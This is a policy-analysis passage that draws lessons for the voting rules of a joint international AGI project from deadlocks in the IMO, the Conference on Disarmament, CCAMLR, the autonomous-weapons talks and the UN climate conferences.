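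Governments can also exert this kind of influence with gifts, and less visibly. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Vreeland 2018) examines how the United States has used aid and International Monetary Fund loans to buy votes in the UN Security Council. It argues that a major power gives favours directly when its public approves of the recipient, and through an international organisation when its public is sceptical. Members of an AGI project might therefore not know that someone had paid for a vote.

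The delay has since grown. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), but the framework was still under consideration, unchanged, after the spring session. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reported that observers in September thought at least two-thirds of states supported central pricing with rewards for early adopters. In November a working group failed to agree on a text, and several delegations argued that Annex VI could not include compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

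In December members approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two sets of targets with one, which would split in two at an unspecified date. The outline would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the common fund. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption of the original plan must now wait until October 2027, and Tuvalu has threatened to go to international courts.

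Supporters may have hesitated to force a vote because winning it would not have guaranteed that the framework took effect. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* noted in 2025 that states with more than half of the registered tonnage could overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Liberia and Panama, which had both voted for delay, together register roughly a third of the world's fleet. Each country has one vote on whether the IMO adopts a rule, but the countries with the most tonnage have the most power to overturn it afterward. An AGI project would have the same difficulty if the members with the most chips could refuse to obey a pause.

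More would also be at stake with AGI. UCL's researchers expected the original framework to raise $11–12 billion a year, and the United States was willing to threaten dozens of governments over it. A country that expected AGI to decide its military or economic position would probably threaten more, and small members without chips would be the easiest to threaten. Those members could also be harmed by other countries' decisions, much as Tuvalu is harmed by emissions it did not cause.

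A two-year postponement in shipping means more warming and more investment in the wrong fuels, but in AGI development two years might cover the whole period in which a pause could have helped. Postponing a vote on stopping a training run would in effect be a decision to continue it, and a simple majority could postpone the vote even if the project required two-thirds to approve the run. Cautious founders could prevent this with a rule that training stops whenever members adjourn without a decision.

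## How wide membership affected restraint in bodies that decide by consensus

Opponents of the shipping rules needed a majority to postpone them. In a body that decides by consensus, a single member can block a rule by objecting, so each new member adds a possible veto. Consensus is slightly looser than unanimity, because members can stay silent or abstain without stopping a decision. Scher and colleagues want their council to decide by consensus, as governments already do on disarmament, Antarctic fishing and climate change.

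### Pakistan and the material for nuclear weapons

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiates arms control treaties, grew out of a committee of ten states that met in 1960. Membership rose to 18 in 1962, 26 in 1969, 40 in 1979 and 61 in June 1996. It now has 65 members, including every state with nuclear weapons, according to Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026). The conference and its predecessors negotiated the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, but the conference has not concluded a treaty since 1996.

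In August of that year India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests after more than two years of negotiation. It objected that the text did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date, and that the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it.

Members next wanted a treaty against producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. The great powers delayed it for a decade. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused, and for several years it also opposed any verification of the treaty. In May 2009 all the members agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty talks, but Pakistan then blocked the procedural steps needed to start them. The conference has to agree on a new programme every year, so the agreement lapsed when the session ended. Pakistan has opposed the talks ever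 since.

Pakistan objects that India has more fissile material. A ban on new production would make that advantage permanent, so Pakistan wants any treaty to cover existing stocks as well. The absence of talks suits Pakistan, because it leaves every state free to produce. Britain, France, Russia and the United States say they have stopped making fissile material for weapons, but Pakistan has kept making it while blocking the talks.

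A state that is behind in AI could raise the same objection to a pause in training, since the leading states would keep the models they had already finished. To get its agreement, the founders might have to limit how the leading states used those models during the pause. The limits would be a real sacrifice for the leading states, and they would also make the pause safer.

### When Antarctic fishing needs agreement

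The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has regulated fishing in the Southern Ocean since 1982. Its founders chose consensus so that the rules would bind everyone likely to fish there, according to *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique* (2026). CCAMLR has 27 members, including the European Union.

In 2009 CCAMLR promised a network of protected areas. Seventeen years later it has created two, and five more proposals are waiting, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*. It created the most recent one in the Ross Sea in 2016. In October 2026 Argentina and Chile again proposed protecting 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, with support from Brazil and Uruguay. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill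 rules* (2026) reports that China and Russia blocked the proposal. It was the tenth year in a row without a new reserve, according to Heath's *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026).

Fishing interests also lost at the same meeting. Norway failed to get consensus for a larger catch of krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat. Britain proposed a catch limit for toothfish around the island of South Georgia. Russia demanded an international survey of the stock first, and the fishery remains closed, according to Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*. The table shows what each failure to agree meant for the fish.

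| Proposal | Outcome | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve near the Antarctic Peninsula | China and Russia blocked it | Fishing may continue there |
| Higher krill limit | Norway found no consensus | The limit stays at 620,000 tonnes a year |
| New rule to spread krill catches between areas | No consensus | Boats may concentrate where they like, up to the overall limit |
| Toothfish catch limit at South Georgia | Russia's demands prevented it | The fishery stays closed |

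All four cases had the same members and the same decision rule. Consensus favoured conservation when members had to agree before fishing could go ahead, but it favoured fishing when they had to agree before protections could be introduced. Likewise, a joint AGI project that decided by consensus would restrain training only if each run needed the members' agreement.

CCAMLR used to divide the krill catch among several areas so that boats would not empty the best feeding grounds, but the rule lapsed in 2024 because members did not renew it. The next year the fleet reached the annual limit early for the first time, and it did so again in 2026. The krill rule's expiry gave the fleet more freedom, whereas under Aarne and Petrie's proposal AI chips would lock when their rules expired. Founders who want safety rules to be temporary should therefore specify that AI work stops when a rule expires.

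The krill limit also became stricter in practice, although nobody changed it. The catch was about 126,000 tonnes in 2009, so the limit of 620,000 tonnes did not restrict fishing. Now the fleet wants to catch more than the limit, and any cautious member can block an increase. A fixed cap on training compute would instead become less strict over time.

A closed default helps only if members respect it. After Russia blocked a toothfish catch limit in 2021, Britain, which administers South Georgia, licensed boats to fish there anyway. Members of an AGI project could similarly disagree about whether an unapproved run was forbidden or just unregulated, so the treaty would need to specify which.

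China changed its approach at the 2026 meeting, where it proposed a reserve of its own in a part of the Southern Ocean it called the Cosmonauts Sea. It also proposed redefining protected areas so that they would be limited in size and duration and provide for fishing. Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, found that these changes mirror ones Russia has pushed. If the other members accept them to end the deadlock, CCAMLR might create more reserves, but with weaker protection. Members of an AGI project could face a similar offer, such as a one-month pause on only the largest training runs.

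### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

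In November they met to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

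On 21 November the parties settled on a compromise. Experts will spend two years writing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. In the meantime, states may develop and use such weapons, subject to the general laws of war.

The result looks quite different in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United States neither voted against nor abstained. Egypt voted in favour, and its delegate said that no algorithm should be in full control of decisions to kill, as reported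 in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

Support has stayed high since. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026 the First Committee approved, with 163 votes in favour, a resolution that called on states to negotiate an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Small changes in these totals mean little, because they partly depend on which states are present. In 2024, for example, five states added their votes between the committee stage and the final one (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*).

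Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up very little by voting yes. The support in Geneva is better evidence of what governments would accept, because governments there were discussing a treaty they might have to obey. Even there, about 100 of 128 parties were in support, which would just have met the three-quarters majority that the International Whaling Commission uses. Majority voting would probably have started treaty negotiations in 2026, but it could not have made the United States, Russia or Israel sign a treaty.

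Consensus therefore took longer and produced a weaker result, but one that still includes the states that build the weapons. Whether their inclusion is worth the delay depends on how fast the technology advances. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and two years of expert drafting would be far too slow for a decision about a training run.

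### Climate talks without a voting rule

The parties to the UN climate convention have never adopted rules for voting. At their first conference, in 1995, they could not agree on what majority a decision should need, and oil exporters were among those who insisted on consensus. Since then they have applied the draft rules of procedure, except the one on voting.

Small island states have pressed for limits from the beginning. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago proposed, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, that rich countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted binding cuts. All three countries belonged to the Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, which works with China.

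The same conflict helped to block the main agreement at COP31, the climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026, where the proposed pact had no standing without consensus. The draft text did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai three years earlier to transition away from them. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the draft. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia had opposed stronger language on fossil fuels.

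In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for the collapse. They say that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its flaws, and that the EU threatened to walk out. Their account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources, and other reports give the oil exporters more of the blame. But both sides used their veto, as the exporters kept fossil fuels out of the text and the EU and its allies then rejected what was left.

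Without a new agreement, earlier agreements stayed in force and countries went on burning fossil fuels under their existing national plans. Refusing a weak text therefore did nothing to cut emissions, though it may have protected the Dubai commitment from a text that left it out. If an AGI project kept its old safety threshold until everyone agreed on a new one, cautious members would face the same choice between accepting a small improvement and holding out for a larger one while training continued under the old threshold.

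Chairs of the UN climate talks have occasionally declared consensus over a country's objection. At Cancún in 2010 the chair declared a package of decisions adopted despite Bolivia's objection, saying that one country could not have a veto. Two years later, in Doha, the chair overrode Russia in the same way. Russia retaliated in 2013 by holding up part of the next round of talks, and it had decision-making put on the agenda. Governments again failed to finish that item at COP31, so under the draft rules it moved to the next conference.

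Letting a chair overrule a lone objector is an unreliable way for a project to escape deadlock. Bolivia could do little when it was overruled, but a state with frontier laboratories and its own chips could leave, so a chair would probably not risk overruling it.

### Whether more members caused the deadlocks

The Conference on Disarmament is weaker evidence that growth causes deadlock than it first appears. It took in 23 new members in June 1996, failed to adopt the test ban two months later and has concluded no treaty since. But India, which blocked the test ban, had belonged since there were 18 members. China, Russia and the United States, which delayed the fissile material talks before 2009, would have belonged to any smaller disarmament body.

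Enlargement is easier to blame for Pakistan's veto, because Pakistan joined in the expansion of 1969. If the membership had stayed at 18, Pakistan could not have blocked the talks. But it could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty, and India would have been unlikely to stop production while Pakistan continued. The veto therefore prevented a treaty among the other members, which would have been worth much less than one that included Pakistan.

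In the other bodies, the main blockers would have been members even if membership had been narrower. The Soviet Union was an original signatory of the Antarctic convention and Russia took over its seat, so Russian opposition alone would have stopped the reserves even if China had never joined. Any small group that wanted to control autonomous weapons would include the United States and Russia. In 2022 Russia alone blocked an agreed outcome at the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The 2026 review also failed, but this time several countries were prepared to obstruct it and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided.

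The number of members mattered little in these cases because one member was certain to object, so the chance of agreement was already zero and adding members could not reduce it. If founders admit the United States and China under a consensus rule and want something that either firmly opposes, also admitting Brazil would not make agreement any less likely.

But these cases are all failures, so they don't show how large memberships slowed or weakened the agreements that were reached. Size does cause delay. The COP31 talks ran almost 50 hours over time, several groups complained that nobody had consulted them for days, and negotiators received the final texts as many delegations were leaving. Bodies with 40 members or fewer negotiated the bans on biological and chemical weapons by consensus. The great powers wanted those treaties, which probably mattered more than the size of the bodies, but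 a larger group might well have taken longer.

Large bodies are also more vulnerable to objections from small members when the great powers agree. If the United States and China both wanted to pause a training run, a consensus rule would let any other member block the pause, including one that a company or a rival had paid. That situation has been rare in the bodies described here, but it is the one in which a joint AGI project would be most useful.

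### Whether developing states act together

Developing countries were on both sides of each dispute. The table leaves out rich countries and Russia.

| Dispute | Wanted the restriction | Resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic reserves | Argentina, Chile, Brazil, Uruguay | China |
| Autonomous weapons | Brazil, Mexico, Panama (2026); Egypt (2023) | India, Mali, Niger (2023) |
| Naming fossil fuels at COP31 | Panama, Marshall Islands | Saudi Arabia |

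Other votes at the United Nations have divided states differently. In 2025 the First Committee adopted a text on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9. The opponents included Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel and Russia, according to the United Nations. Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* reports that a year later 180 states supported a Pakistani-backed resolution on regional arms control, and only India and Israel voted against it.

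A state's potential losses predict its position better than its income does. Pakistan makes fissile material, China takes more than a third of the krill catch and Saudi Arabia sells oil, while the Marshall Islands could disappear under the sea. Brazil wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but has not joined the treaty on cluster munitions, which Brazilian companies have made.

Chatterjee and Kung report that even the Alliance of Small Island States was split at COP31, with some members joining the EU in demanding a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels and others telling the conference's presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support including the roadmap. That figure is probably too high because it adds up whole negotiating groups, some of which were visibly split.

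Developing countries cooperate more closely on money and procedure. In Antalya, a wide range of them objected to a draft that gave no baseline for tripling finance to help poor countries adapt, and the Group of 77 went to the presidency together. The members of a joint AGI project might divide in the same way. A large group of states that put development first could jointly insist on access to models, computing power and a say in the rules, but vote on a particular pause according to what each would lose by it.

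### Leaving for another forum

Governments that cannot get consensus sometimes take the proposal elsewhere. When India blocked the test ban treaty in Geneva, Australia brought the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Other groups have gone outside the weapons convention to write their own treaties with willing states. The table shows which states stayed out.

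| Treaty | Where consensus had failed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; the United States and China never ratified |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Brazil |
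| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews | All nine states with nuclear weapons |

In each case the new forum produced a stricter text than consensus would have allowed, and the states with the most weapons ignored it. The drawback is clearest in the test ban, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. This in effect let India keep the veto it had used in Geneva. Negotiators of the later treaties dropped that kind of condition, so those treaties could take effect without the great powers.

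Such treaties can still influence states outside them. Only North Korea is known to have tested nuclear weapons after 1998, although the test ban has never entered into force. The effect may not last. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the text states failed to adopt at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review warned that Russia, China and the United States might resume testing. States outside a treaty can also weaken its members' commitment to it. Five countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, have decided to leave the landmine treaty because Russia never joined it.

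The Assembly took a more modest step on fissile material in 2012, when it set up a group of experts from 25 states to discuss what a treaty might contain. Pakistan declined to take part. The experts could clarify the options but not start negotiations.

Governments are making similar moves on fishing and climate. The High Seas Treaty, whose first conference of parties is approaching, lets members create protected areas by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails. It also bars them from undermining existing bodies, so it may not help much in waters that CCAMLR manages. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes a separate process, named after the Colombian city of Santa Marta, begun by governments that want to move away from fossil fuels. Joining is voluntary, so this process can move faster than the UN talks, but oil exporters can stay out of it.

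A separate treaty to pause AI would have the same weakness. If the cautious members of a deadlocked AGI project signed one without the United States and China, most frontier training would continue. The signatories would have more influence than the countries that banned landmines only if they included the countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines, and if those countries were willing to stop selling them.
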